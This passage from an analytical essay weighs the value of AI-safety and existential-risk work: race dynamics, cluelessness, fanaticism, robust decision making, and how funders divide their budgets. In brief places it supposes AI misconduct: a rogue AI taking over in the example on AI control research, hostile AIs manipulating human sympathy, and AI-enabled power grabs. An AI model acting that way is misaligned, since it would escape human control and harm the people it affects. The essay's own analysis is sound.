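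American AI companies have little room to slow down without losing their lead over Chinese ones. Epoch AI, which tracks the capabilities of AI models, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If American companies stopped for six months while Chinese ones continued at the same speed, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month, and a four-month lead would become a two-month deficit.

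The United States' lead looks more comfortable when measured by computing power. If the United States moved half of its AI computing power from frontier research to safety, it would still have four and a half times as much as China for research. Doubling the number of AI researchers won't double the speed of progress, but even if speed rose only with the square root of computing power, the United States would still progress about twice as fast as China.

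Parrack thinks most of the risk comes from "double whammies", such as slowing down while export controls on chips fail. If China tripled its computing power while the United States halved what it used for research, the US-to-China ratio would fall from 9 to 1.5. On the square-root assumption, the American advantage in speed would be only about 20 per cent. The two events may well happen together, since a government that has lost interest in the race may also stop enforcing export controls.

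CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* challenges the use of national totals. It argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the American leaders, and that China had enough for training runs of about 100,000 chips. This weakens Parrack's case as it applies to the next model or two. But CSIS also expects a frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, and at that scale it would be much harder to make up for a national shortage by concentrating chips. The objection is also weaker against RAND's point about AI workers, because a country needs chips to run its models as well as to train them.

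The downside of "pacing" depends on what the term means, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calls it vague in its assessment of the employees' statement. IFP supports some preparation, partly because a public backlash against AI could otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. But it says that nobody should lightly decide to slow down, given the benefits at stake. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by only 1 or 2 per cent.

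A complete halt would set a country back far more, but according to Astral Codex Ten, most people who discuss one want China to stop as well. In a mutual pause, neither side loses ground as long as both comply, so the outcome depends on whether each can check on the other. The cost of slowing down therefore includes the tools for verification. A country with these tools can pause on better terms than one that must trust its rival or stop alone.

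### The models compared

The table leaves out the figures, since most of them change with the inputs.

| Model | What it counts | What it leaves out | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy on science | Income, health, deaths from engineered pathogens, extinction | Risks from AI itself | Speed up on superforecasters' figures unless the future is worth an enormous amount; on experts' figures, slow down if it is worth over about a century |
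| Jones on AI and growth | Consumption, survival and, in an extension, longer lives | Pausing for safety work; growth without AI | Stop early if extra wealth soon loses its value; accept more risk for longer lives |
| Growiec and Prettner on AI takeover | Welfare under abundance or extinction | Accidents, misuse, limits on energy | Spend heavily on safety; perhaps don't build the AI |
| Jones on spending | The lives of existing people; future generations in some cases | How to find spending that works | Spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year in most cases |
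| Growiec and Prettner on impatience | Individual deaths, births, extinction | Changes in the risk over time | Expect people to invest too little in prevention |
| Binder on deployment | Background danger against the risk of launching | Most differences between people | Wait until safety improves no faster than the background danger accumulates |
| Bostrom on timing | Length and quality of existing people's lives | People not yet born, digital minds | Develop quickly, then pause briefly before deployment |
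| Parrack for Forethought | Computing power, research speed, AI workers | How much safety a slowdown would buy | The United States can probably afford to slow down if export controls hold |

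## When the effects cannot be estimated

All of these models need at least rough estimates of effects that may reach centuries ahead. Some philosophers think that for many actions nobody can make such estimates. They call this problem cluelessness, which means having no grounds to say whether an action's total effects are good or bad in expectation. If they are right about the verification programme, nobody can justify saying that its net effect is positive, let alone that it is a benefit of 0.01 percentage points.

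### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) starts with someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys home, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds very probably means a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do is then an effect of helping the old lady.

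An action's good and bad effects almost certainly don't cancel out, even roughly. If an action has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n. With a hundred such effects, the total is typically about 10 units above or below zero, and with a million it is about 1,000.

The unforeseeable effects of a small act, such as helping an old lady across the road, cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If both get the same probability, they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and walking on. Greaves calls this the simple problem of cluelessness and considers it harmless.

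Greaves's argument relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. The principle is notorious for giving contradictory answers. If you know only that I'm about to take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be a half if you count two possibilities, red and not red, but a tenth if you count ten possible colours. She replies that this only shows the principle needs limits. It clearly works for two stories that are identical except that "helped" and "didn't help" are swapped.

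Other cases lack this symmetry. Charity evaluators recommend the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bednets, mainly because the nets save young children's lives. Saving these children also affects population size for generations. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and others that it would be harmful, and the effect could be bigger than the direct benefit. The two sets of arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight. Greaves calls a case complex when there are reasons to think one action's unforeseen effects would be much better, other reasons to think they would be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two.

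The effects of the verification programme probably cannot be estimated. Its tools could help rival governments to stop racing to develop AI. They could also help two dominant powers to police everyone else's computing for centuries, or delay an AI that would have prevented some other disaster. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because learning about one would tell us little about the others.

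### Using a set of probabilities

One way to represent this kind of ignorance is to use a whole set of probabilities, containing every one that the evidence allows. The model of the verification programme took two possible values for the chance of harm, 1 and 9 per cent, and averaged them to get 5. But a modeller may have no reason to think the two equally likely. If the chance of harm, q, could be anything from 1 to 9 per cent, then:

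net benefit = 0.03 − 0.4q = between −0.006 and +0.026 percentage points

Under a common rule for such sets, called maximality, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. The programme is better than doing nothing at 1 per cent and worse at 9 per cent, so the two are unranked. This differs from a tie, because if the two were exactly equal, a redesign that added 0.001 points whatever the chance of harm would make the programme better. With the redesign, the range becomes −0.005 to +0.027, so the two are still unranked.

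The rule does settle some choices. The safe alternative, worth 0.004 points with no chance of harm, is better than doing nothing under every probability, so the funder can rule out doing nothing but still can't rank the safe alternative against the programme. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) points out that an action that is certain to beat inaction isn't necessarily better than one that is not certain to.

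Greaves considers three views of what people may do when their options are unranked. On the first, they may choose either, just as they may when two options are equally good. But this doesn't explain why many donors feel uneasy about complex cases, since nobody minds picking between equally good options. On the second view, neither option is permissible, which seems harsh when neither involves anything terrible. On the third, there is no fact about whether either option is permissible. Greaves tentatively finds this the best explanation of the unease, though it doesn't help anyone to choose.

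Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) argues that many priorities proposed by effective altruists are hard to defend if people accept maximality and admit how little they know about indirect effects. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, the commenter Halstead replies that probabilities should always be precise. He adds that similar arguments would make him clueless about his own interests, yet he still wouldn't walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. Greaves raises a related doubt, noting that people choose degrees, jobs and whether to have children on inconclusive arguments, and most of them accept this.

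Another argument for precision is that unranked options can lead to a foolish series of trades. A funder who holds the redesigned programme could swap it for doing nothing, since the two are unranked, and then swap that for the original programme, which is definitely worse than the redesigned one. In a 2026 summary of his argument, also titled *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni replies that this objection assumes people must ignore their earlier choices. A funder who remembers the redesigned programme can refuse the second swap and avoid the loss. But then two funders facing the same pair of options might have to choose differently because of what they held before.

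### What nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni's own argument starts from unawareness. People have never thought of many of the ways an action could turn out, and they describe most of the others very loosely. "AI takes over", for example, covers both an AI that leaves humans a share of the universe and one that leaves them nothing. Filling in such descriptions differently can reverse a model's result.

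DiGiovanni illustrates this with research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they have harmful goals. He supposes that somebody's values will soon become permanent, and multiplies the change in each outcome's probability by its value. Two of his combinations differ in a single input:

| Whose values last | Change in probability | Value, first version | Value, second version |
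|---|---|---|---|
| A rogue AI's | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans' | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans' | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Any other outcome | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The research makes a takeover less likely in both versions, but in the second it makes the future worse. This can happen even if a future shaped by benevolent humans is worth more than one run by a rogue AI. Nearly half of the probability taken from the AI goes to "any other outcome", which is worth nothing here, so the human future must be worth 1.42, about twice as much as the AI's, for the research to break even. In other combinations the research itself backfires, for example by making AI companies complacent.

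DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers and that no evidence justifies narrower ranges. But in a passage he quotes, Greaves and MacAskill say that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. He thinks they greatly underestimate how often such work could backfire. His table doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it assumes wide ranges without showing that they have to be so wide.

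DiGiovanni argues that the unknown effects cannot be assumed to cancel out like those in the old lady example, because learning about one effect should change what people expect of the rest. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds realises that the campaign could help hostile AIs win human sympathy. This is some reason to expect other unexpected harms, but nobody knows how strong a reason. People also tend to think of possibilities that interest them, so the ones they know about may be a biased sample.

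Several critics think DiGiovanni goes too far. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where a problem becomes too poorly understood for anyone to trust their best guess. He answers that judgement should stop where the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues more broadly that people may still be able to form a reasonable view on a hard question, and that they can't know this is impossible before they have investigated it.

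This seems the better attitude to a particular grant. The programme breaks even at a 7.5 per cent chance of harm, so if tests narrowed the range from 1–9 to 1–6 per cent, it would be better than doing nothing at every probability in that range. But tests can only cover harms that somebody has thought of, so they would weaken DiGiovanni's argument without answering it.

In 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. It drew 76 essays, but the judges withheld the top prize of up to 50,000 dollars because none had changed their minds much (Aldred 2026, *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition*). This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Mogensen.

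One winning essay argues that even people who accept imprecise probabilities can rule out more options than maximality does. Suppose option A is worth 10 under one probability and −10 under another, option B is the reverse, and option C is worth −1 under both. Maximality allows C, because neither A nor B beats it under both probabilities. But tossing a coin between A and B is worth 0 under both, which is better than C. One judge liked the argument but doubted that being best under a single probability is a strong reason to choose an option, since the same option may look terrible under the others.

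Magnus Vinding's essay, which shared second place, proposes degrees of preference. One possible measure is the difference between the midpoints of two ranges, divided by the sum of their half-widths. For the programme against doing nothing, the score is 0.01/0.016, or about 0.63. A score of 1 would mean that the whole range favours the programme. The measure gives the funder some guidance, but it depends on where the range ends. If the chance of harm could be as high as 12 per cent, the score would fall to 0.18. One of the judges doubted that anyone can locate these boundaries well enough to use them.

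DiGiovanni says in his summary that his argument for cluelessness affects only reasons that depend on total consequences for everyone, everywhere. A clueless funder could still have reasons of honesty, compassion or loyalty, and these might favour a local hospital over the verification programme. Some people say they may as well act as if cluelessness is false, because if it is true, it doesn't matter what they do. But a funder who did this could choose the programme when their remaining reasons favoured the hospital.

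### Whether the long-term future is good

Even a funder who knew that an action would prevent extinction might not know whether that was good. In the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) points out that well-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction assume people will have good lives, on average, for between 100 million and 10 billion years. Forecasts are not nearly reliable enough to support that assumption. Philip Tetlock's 20-year study found that the accuracy of expert political predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead, and some demographers think population forecasts shouldn't extend much beyond 30 years. Kruus also cites Karl Popper's argument that the course of history depends on new knowledge, which nobody can predict without already having it.

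Kruus distinguishes strong and weak forms of ignorance about whether the distant future is good on balance. In the strong form, people know nothing about this, so the future's possible good and bad values cancel. In the weak form, they know something but should adjust their estimates for their uncertainty. He finds that under the strong form, existential risk reduction is less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

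That ranking must depend on how much a programme achieves, because preventing extinction also saves the people alive now. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the verification programme's net 0.01-point reduction in risk would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at about 12 dollars each. Charity evaluators usually estimate that the best health charities save a life for several thousand dollars. The programme would therefore be far more cost-effective, even if the long-term future counted for nothing. But its figures are invented, and a real programme might achieve a thousandth as much.

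The strong form also requires an exact balance. Suppose the future is equally likely to contain the equivalent of 100 trillion good lives or 100 trillion bad ones. Its expected value is zero. If the chance of the good future is 51 per cent, the expected value is 2 trillion good lives. If it is 49 per cent, the expected value is 2 trillion bad lives, and preventing extinction does enormous harm in expectation. Nobody can tell 49 from 51 per cent here. A modeller who accepts both probabilities as reasonable faces a complex case again and cannot rank survival against extinction as far as future people are concerned.

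### Tiny chances of vast value

When the possible value is this large, a minute probability can decide the result. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, which Kruus quotes, is that 10²⁴ people are still to come in expectation. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 10¹⁶ lives. Suppose an eccentric inventor's scheme has a one-in-a-trillion chance of achieving this cut:

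10⁻¹² × 10¹⁶ = 10,000 lives

Someone who maximises expected value should therefore prefer the scheme to a clinic that is certain to save 9,000 people. If a sceptic shows that the chance is a thousand times smaller, the inventor can point to a future a million times larger. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

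Hayden Wilkinson accepts this view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments can be put as a chain of gambles. Most people would give up a certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a 99 per cent chance of saving a million, and would probably give that up for a slightly smaller chance of saving a billion. If each step keeps 99 per cent of the previous probability and multiplies the lives by 1,000, the probability falls to one in a trillion after about 2,750 steps. Anyone who prefers the original 1,000 lives to the final gamble must reject one of the steps or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

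*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) defends ignoring very small probabilities. This rules out the inventor's scheme and fits how most people behave, but the answer can then depend on how people divide up a decision. The verification programme's expected benefit, before subtracting harm, equals a 3-in-10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which hardly anyone would ignore. If 10,000 donors each gave 1,000 dollars to the programme, each donor's share would be 3 in 100 million. Under a rule of ignoring probabilities below one in a million, every donor should ignore the benefit even though the group shouldn't.

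Another response is to be averse to risk, but it matters which risk. A simple way to model this is to start from the worst outcome and count each possible improvement by the square of its probability. The programme has a 5 per cent chance of adding 0.4 points of risk, a 92 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 3 per cent chance of removing one point:

−0.4 + 0.95² × 0.4 + 0.03² × 1 ≈ −0.04

A funder who applies this to the programme's own effects should reject the programme, but one who applies it to the fate of humanity should accept it. If the probability of survival is 80 per cent, the programme raises it to 80.01 per cent, and the square of 0.8001 is larger than the square of 0.8. The first funder is averse to having done harm, while the second is averse to things turning out badly for everyone. The second attitude seems more appropriate for someone who cares about the long-term future.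 It doesn't always favour survival, since it would also give extra weight to any chance that the surviving future is terrible.

A theory can also avoid fanaticism by letting additional value count for less when there is already a lot of it. Wilkinson objects that decisions would then depend on distant events that nobody can change. The value of saving another thousand people might depend on how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt, so a funder might have to study ancient history before choosing a grant.

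### Planning without agreed probabilities

If people cannot agree on the probabilities, planners can use robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed for choosing a plan without relying on them. Analysts test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of scenarios, look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to address them, and test it again. They prefer a plan that does tolerably well in most scenarios to one that does very well in the scenario they consider most likely.

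Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 models of the climate and economy from published work, found the best policy for each, and tested every policy in every model. They then calculated each policy's regret in each model, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that model. They used probabilities within each model but did not assign probabilities to the models themselves.

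The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximises expected welfare, treating all the models as equally likely, takes nearly 30 years longer. They differ because the maximum regret from emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much is about fifteen times that from emitting the same amount too little.

The same method works on the verification programme. The table gives the net reduction in risk, in percentage points, for three illustrative scenarios with different chances of harm. The last plan is to build the tools now but release them only after outsiders have tried to cheat them. This is assumed to lose some of the benefit but avoid the harm.

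| Plan | Hard to cheat (1%) | Easy to cheat (9%) | Very easy to cheat (20%) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 0.026 | −0.006 | −0.050 | 0.054 |
| Fund the safe alternative | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Release after testing | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |

Releasing the tools immediately fails if they are too easy to cheat, and testing them first addresses that problem. Testing before release is not the best plan in any scenario, but its largest regret is much smaller than any other plan's.

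The result still depends heavily on which scenarios are included. Without the third scenario and the tested version, releasing at once would have a largest regret of 0.010, the smallest of the three remaining plans. Adding the third scenario raises this to 0.054, and the safe alternative then has the smallest. The method doesn't require a probability for the third scenario, but someone still has to judge it plausible enough to include. The method also can't test a plan against a scenario nobody has imagined, so the problem of unawareness remains.

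Analysts also need a measure of success before they can say a plan has failed. Rennels and colleagues use a function that converts each future into a quantity of welfare, and the table above uses existential risk. Someone who cared more about preventing new government surveillance powers might rank the plans differently.

### Whose values the models contain

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small and unusual group has chosen these measures for everybody else. They describe the field's dominant outlook as "techno-utopian", which combines the beliefs that people should explore ways of living beyond the human, that more happy lives always make the world better, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes the second belief. The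 main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of the money comes from very rich donors.

These values affect even the definition of the problem. On Bostrom's original account, permanent technological stagnation is an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth could belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this bizarre. They accept that an unpopular view may still be correct, but they worry that experts who rely on a single contested view could recommend dangerous policies to people who don't share it.

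An explicit model makes this kind of objection easier to press, because a critic can change the assumption and see how the result changes. A funder who argued only in words about "humanity's potential" could hide the same assumption much more easily. MacAskill's example put survival at 0.8 and flourishing at 0.1, so raising flourishing to 1 added 36 times as much value as raising survival to 1. Someone who thinks a just and sustainable Earth is close to ideal might set flourishing at 0.8 instead. Raising survival to 1 would then add 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and raising flourishing to 1 would add 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the two gains would be equal.

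Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions openly, so they would presumably welcome this. But a critic can change only the values that the modeller has turned into inputs. None of the calculations for the verification programme includes whether the people exposed to its 5 per cent chance of harm have agreed to that risk. A modeller could add a penalty for acting without consent, but would still choose its size. Cremer and Kemp therefore want the field to bring in people with other values and to let the public deliberate about the policies it proposes.

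## How the results set priorities in AI safety and existential-risk work

An opportunity model gives an estimate for one project, but a funder has to divide a budget among many. The tenth million dollars spent on a problem tends to do less good than the first, so giving everything to the project with the highest estimate would usually be a mistake.

### Where the next dollar does most

Suppose a funder has 40 million dollars to divide between AI safety and biosecurity, and nobody else pays for either. Returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of spending in a field adds the same amount of good. The funder thinks a doubling is worth three times as much in AI safety as in biosecurity. If AI safety gets x million and biosecurity gets y million, then:

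good done = 3 × ln x + ln y, with x + y = 40

If the funder gives x million to AI safety and y million to biosecurity, the next million adds about 3/x in AI safety and 1/y in biosecurity. With an even split of 20 million each, those figures are 0.15 and 0.05, so the funder should move money to AI safety. Moving money stops helping at 30 million for AI safety and 10 million for biosecurity, where the next million adds 0.1 in either field.

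The best split also depends on what other funders have already spent. If they have spent 60 million on AI safety and nothing on biosecurity, the ideal division of the combined 100 million would be 75 million for AI safety and 25 million for biosecurity, so this funder should give AI safety only 15 million and biosecurity 25 million. If the others have spent 120 million on AI safety, all 40 million should go to biosecurity, even though the funder still thinks AI safety matters three times as much.

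A bigger budget lowers the standard a project has to meet. With 80 million dollars, the split would be 60 to 20, and the next million would add only 0.05. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, lowered its threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark as it came to expect more money. It estimates that in a year this may allow about 90 million dollars in grants it might not otherwise have made.

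Mistakes in dividing the budget do limited harm if returns are logarithmic. If the two fields really deserved equal weight, the 30–10 split would do as much good as 34.6 million dollars divided perfectly, so the error would cost the equivalent of 13 per cent of the budget. If returns never diminished, the funder would put all 40 million into whichever field looked slightly better, and a small correction could move the whole sum. The shape of the curve therefore matters a lot, though hardly anyone has measured it for work on existential risk. A logarithm also can't be right for an empty field, because it makes the first dollars almost infinitely valuable even if there is nobody to hire.

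Someone with $10,000 to give can mostly ignore this, because such a small donation hardly changes the value of the next dollar in either field. The money should go wherever that value is highest.

### Dividing money between worldviews

The calculation needs a common unit, which is hard to find when donors disagree about values. Alexander Berger, who runs the large funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that well-studied health programmes can save a life for around 5,000 dollars, and that one dollar can avert ten years of animal suffering. At those rates, 5,000 dollars could save one person or avert 50,000 years of animal suffering.

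If the person saved would live another 60 years, the two options are equally good when a year of animal suffering counts for 0.12 per cent as much as a year of human life. A donor who puts the figure at 1 per cent should give everything to animals until returns diminish, while one who puts it at 0.01 per cent should give everything to people. Better data on farms or clinics wouldn't show which donor is right.

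Averaging over the donor's moral uncertainty doesn't help much. Suppose a donor is 90 per cent confident that animals don't count at all, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a year of an animal's life counts a tenth as much as a year of a human's. The average weight is then 1 per cent, about eight times the break-even value, so the donor would prioritise animals because of a view they think is probably false.

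Coefficient Giving uses worldview diversification, which means dividing resources among several sets of assumptions about what matters and how change happens. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four. One gives priority to measurable gains in health and wellbeing, often for the world's poorest people, and another to preventing global catastrophes. A third emphasises scientific and technological progress, and the fourth extends concern to animals. Coefficient Giving divides its money mostly according to how credible it finds each set, and accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard.

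There is a serious case against splitting a budget across worldviews. An investor who knew which stock would do best would buy only that stock, and a philanthropist can take more risk than an investor because philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy. Coefficient's main reply is that there may be no neutral scale for comparing worldviews, so nobody can say which has the highest expected value. It adds that returns diminish within each worldview, that a funder already working in several fields can change direction quickly, and that lessons from one field often help in another.

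The first two of these replies lead to very different budgets. In the animal example, dividing the money by the donor's credence alone would give animals about 10 per cent. Comparing values on a common scale, with logarithmic returns and a weight of just over eight to one, would give them 89 per cent. When Coefficient Giving first explained the policy in 2016, it said the policy didn't mean an even split, and it still has no precise formula. So it makes the largest division in its budget by judgement and relies more on calculation within each part.

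Separate budgets for different worldviews can also miss projects that would be better by the standards of both. Suppose two worldviews are each allotted 10 million dollars, and the best project within each budget would yield 10 units of value by that worldview's standards. A shared project, perhaps a vaccine technology that would help against both ordinary disease and a catastrophic pandemic, costs 20 million and would yield 15 units by either standard. Neither budget can cover the shared project alone, so funding it requires pooling the two.

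Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model and fund instead build in the comparison between causes. This makes the moral assumptions easier to inspect but doesn't make the results stable. When Rethink Priorities introduced the *Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, it reported that much of the expected value, even of fairly simple short-term projects, comes from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs. A portfolio based on expected value will therefore also depend on those combinations.

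### How Coefficient Giving chooses

Coefficient Giving first selects causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* explains that over the past decade the organisation has come to give much more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, because a problem that looks hopeless in year two may look solvable in year five. Its example is the campaign to let American cities build more housing, which won major reforms after years in which few politicians cared about the issue.

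A cause that passes a quick review gets a longer one, which includes a literature survey and sometimes a few exploratory grants. Coefficient then opens a fund if it expects to find enough good opportunities. At that point it can use judgement to override the scores, and it will stay out of some promising areas if it can't find the right person to lead the work.

For individual grants in health and economic growth, it relies heavily on numbers. One unit is the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns 50,000 dollars a year, and a year of healthy life counts as 100,000 units. A grant normally has to produce at least 2,000 units per dollar, or one year of healthy life for every 50 dollars. Risky grants are judged by their expected value, so a 10 per cent chance of 30,000 units per dollar is as good as a near-certain 3,000.

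Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gives the example of a cheap scanner for detecting lead in paint. For the project to succeed, regulators must validate the scanner, use it in countries where lead paint is a serious problem, and then get the lead out of the market. Coefficient estimated a probability for each step and concluded that the project would cut the world's lead burden by 0.16 per cent in expectation. That is worth about 23,000 years of healthy life for 350,000 dollars, or around 6,500 units per dollar, more than three times the standard.

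The scanner estimate follows the same kind of causal chain as the one for the verification tools, but the evidence for its last step is much stronger because researchers have measured how lead affects health. Coefficient says that similar principles guide all its work, though its methods are most developed for health and wellbeing. Even there, it weighs the numbers alongside expert advice and its opinion of the people running a project, and it may skip the full calculation for grants that are small or hard to model.

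Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to equalise marginal returns by moving money between funds until the last dollar does about as much good in each. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger says it needs to shift some of its attention away from this. Many of its best grants were far above the standard but became possible only after its staff had found a founder or helped to create an organisation, so staff could not have found them by comparing existing proposals.

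Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has since grown quickly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, of which $352 million went out in August. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

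Coefficient gives two main reasons for the growth. Powerful AI may arrive sooner than many experts used to expect, and new donors may soon bring a lot more money, which organisations can use well only if they have had time to hire and plan. Both reasons are about timing and could hold even if no project had become better in itself.

It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved 10 million dollars for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far, 160 million dollars, went to Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research.

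A shorter investigation probably leaves more error in the estimate, and larger errors make the optimizer's curse worse. But in the model of the verification programme, a delay that lost a fifth of the benefit could cancel out the value of even a perfect study. If powerful AI is only a few years away, the delay may well be a bigger loss than the extra error.

According to Coefficient, staff time is the main limit on this growth. When that is true, the right measure is good done per hour of staff time, not per dollar. Suppose a grant of 1 million dollars takes 50 hours to investigate and does 10 units of good, while a grant of 20 million takes 100 hours and does 100 units. The small grant does twice as much good per dollar, but the large one does five times as much per hour. This may partly explain why most of Coefficient's grants of over 20 million dollars for global catastrophic risks date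 from 2026.

### The 80,000 Hours list

80,000 Hours, which directs people rather than money towards causes, published numerical scores for ten causes in 2016. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the scores rated work on risks from AI as over 1,000 times as promising as work on health in developing countries, and readers could take a quiz to see how the ranking changed under their own assumptions.

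The present list uses the same three factors, but 80,000 Hours calls the order a best guess and is "pretty sure" that it is wrong in some ways. It also describes in words how the order would change under different assumptions. Without its assumptions about AI, catastrophic risk, future generations and uncertain projects, factory farming and global health would rise. If animals also didn't count, global health might come first. But someone who cared only about people alive today, but thought AGI could arrive by 2030, might well keep AI and pandemics at the top.

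Because of that last case, the ranking depends less on longtermism than critics might assume, and instead depends heavily on a forecast about AI.

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control, near the top of the list. 80,000 Hours isn't sure how likely or severe they would be, but thinks so few people work on them that they might be an even higher priority for additional people than AI takeover. It also merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict. It removed global priorities research and other "meta" work because it couldn't easily rank ways of finding and solving problems against the problems themselves.

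In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on the transition to AGI, and it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI. Its views on those problems will therefore go out of date, making its ranking less useful for comparing AI with other problems. For instance, if a new remedy made factory farming far more tractable, the ranking might be slow to reflect it.

A lower-ranked problem may still be the better choice for some readers. 80,000 Hours says that people may have 100 times as much impact in work that suits them better, which could outweigh a large difference between problems. It also wants people to spread out as fields fill up, for the same reason that the funder in the first example gave biosecurity 10 million dollars.

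### An analysis taken apart

Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours choose among broad causes. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue more specifically for getting protective AI tools into use sooner. Some of the tools they describe help people foresee problems (e.g. AI forecasters) or cooperate (e.g. automated negotiators and treaty inspectors). Others address a single danger, such as systems that automate AI safety research or detect new pathogens.

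Their analysis has all five parts of an opportunity model, almost entirely in words.

| Part | What Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose | What a funder would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Companies build most valuable tools soon after they become possible | How late each tool would otherwise be |
| Action | Collect training data, write tests, improve the software around models, secure computing power, make tools easier to adopt | The cost of each month gained |
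| Causal chain | The tool arrives sooner, people use it, and the protection is ready before the danger | The probability of each link |
| Value | Lower existential risk, even from a small gain in time | The size of the reduction |
| Harm | Small groups entrench their power, make credible threats or fix bad choices in place | The chance and size of each harm |

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could bring an important tool forward by decades. They expect a gain of perhaps weeks or a few months for tools that are obviously profitable or fashionable, but think many months or even years may be possible for tools that are harder to imagine or sell. A funder who followed this reasoning would avoid the most popular products, however useful they might be.

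The benefit of getting a protective tool a few months sooner depends on how fast AI is progressing. Suppose a project brings the tool forward by six months, and without the project it would have been equally likely to arrive at any time from five years before the dangerous capability to five years after it. There is a 5 per cent chance that the tool would have been up to six months late, in which case the project makes it arrive first. If AI progress is so fast that the range is only one year either way, the chance rises to 25 per cent. This supports Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's point that small gains can reverse the order of two capabilities when progress is rapid.

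But reversing the order matters only if a gap of a few months is dangerous. With a 1 per cent risk for each year without protection, the six months would reduce the total risk by about 0.24 percentage points in the slow case and 0.19 in the fast one. The reduction is smaller in the fast case because the gap would have been short anyway, even though the project reverses the order more often. Faster progress makes the tools more valuable only if the risk per month rises with it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give a reason to expect this, which is that when progress is fast, a few months could separate systems of very different ability, but they don't estimate how much the risk would rise.

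They discuss harm in the main text mostly in connection with coordination tools, and in the appendices they consider whether building useful applications would also speed up AI in general. The one precaution they suggest, in a note, is to choose tests that improve the intended skill without improving many others. They count it as an advantage that one group can usually speed up a tool without anyone else's agreement, but this also exposes the work to the unilateralist's curse.

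*AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends that perhaps 30 per cent of people in the existential-risk field focus on these tools now, with more than half doing related work later. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't derive the 30 per cent from a model. With logarithmic returns, it would be the right share if a 1 per cent increase in work on the tools did 43 per cent as much good as a 1 per cent increase in everything else the field does (0.3/0.7). If companies are already building many of the same tools, the field's share should be smaller.

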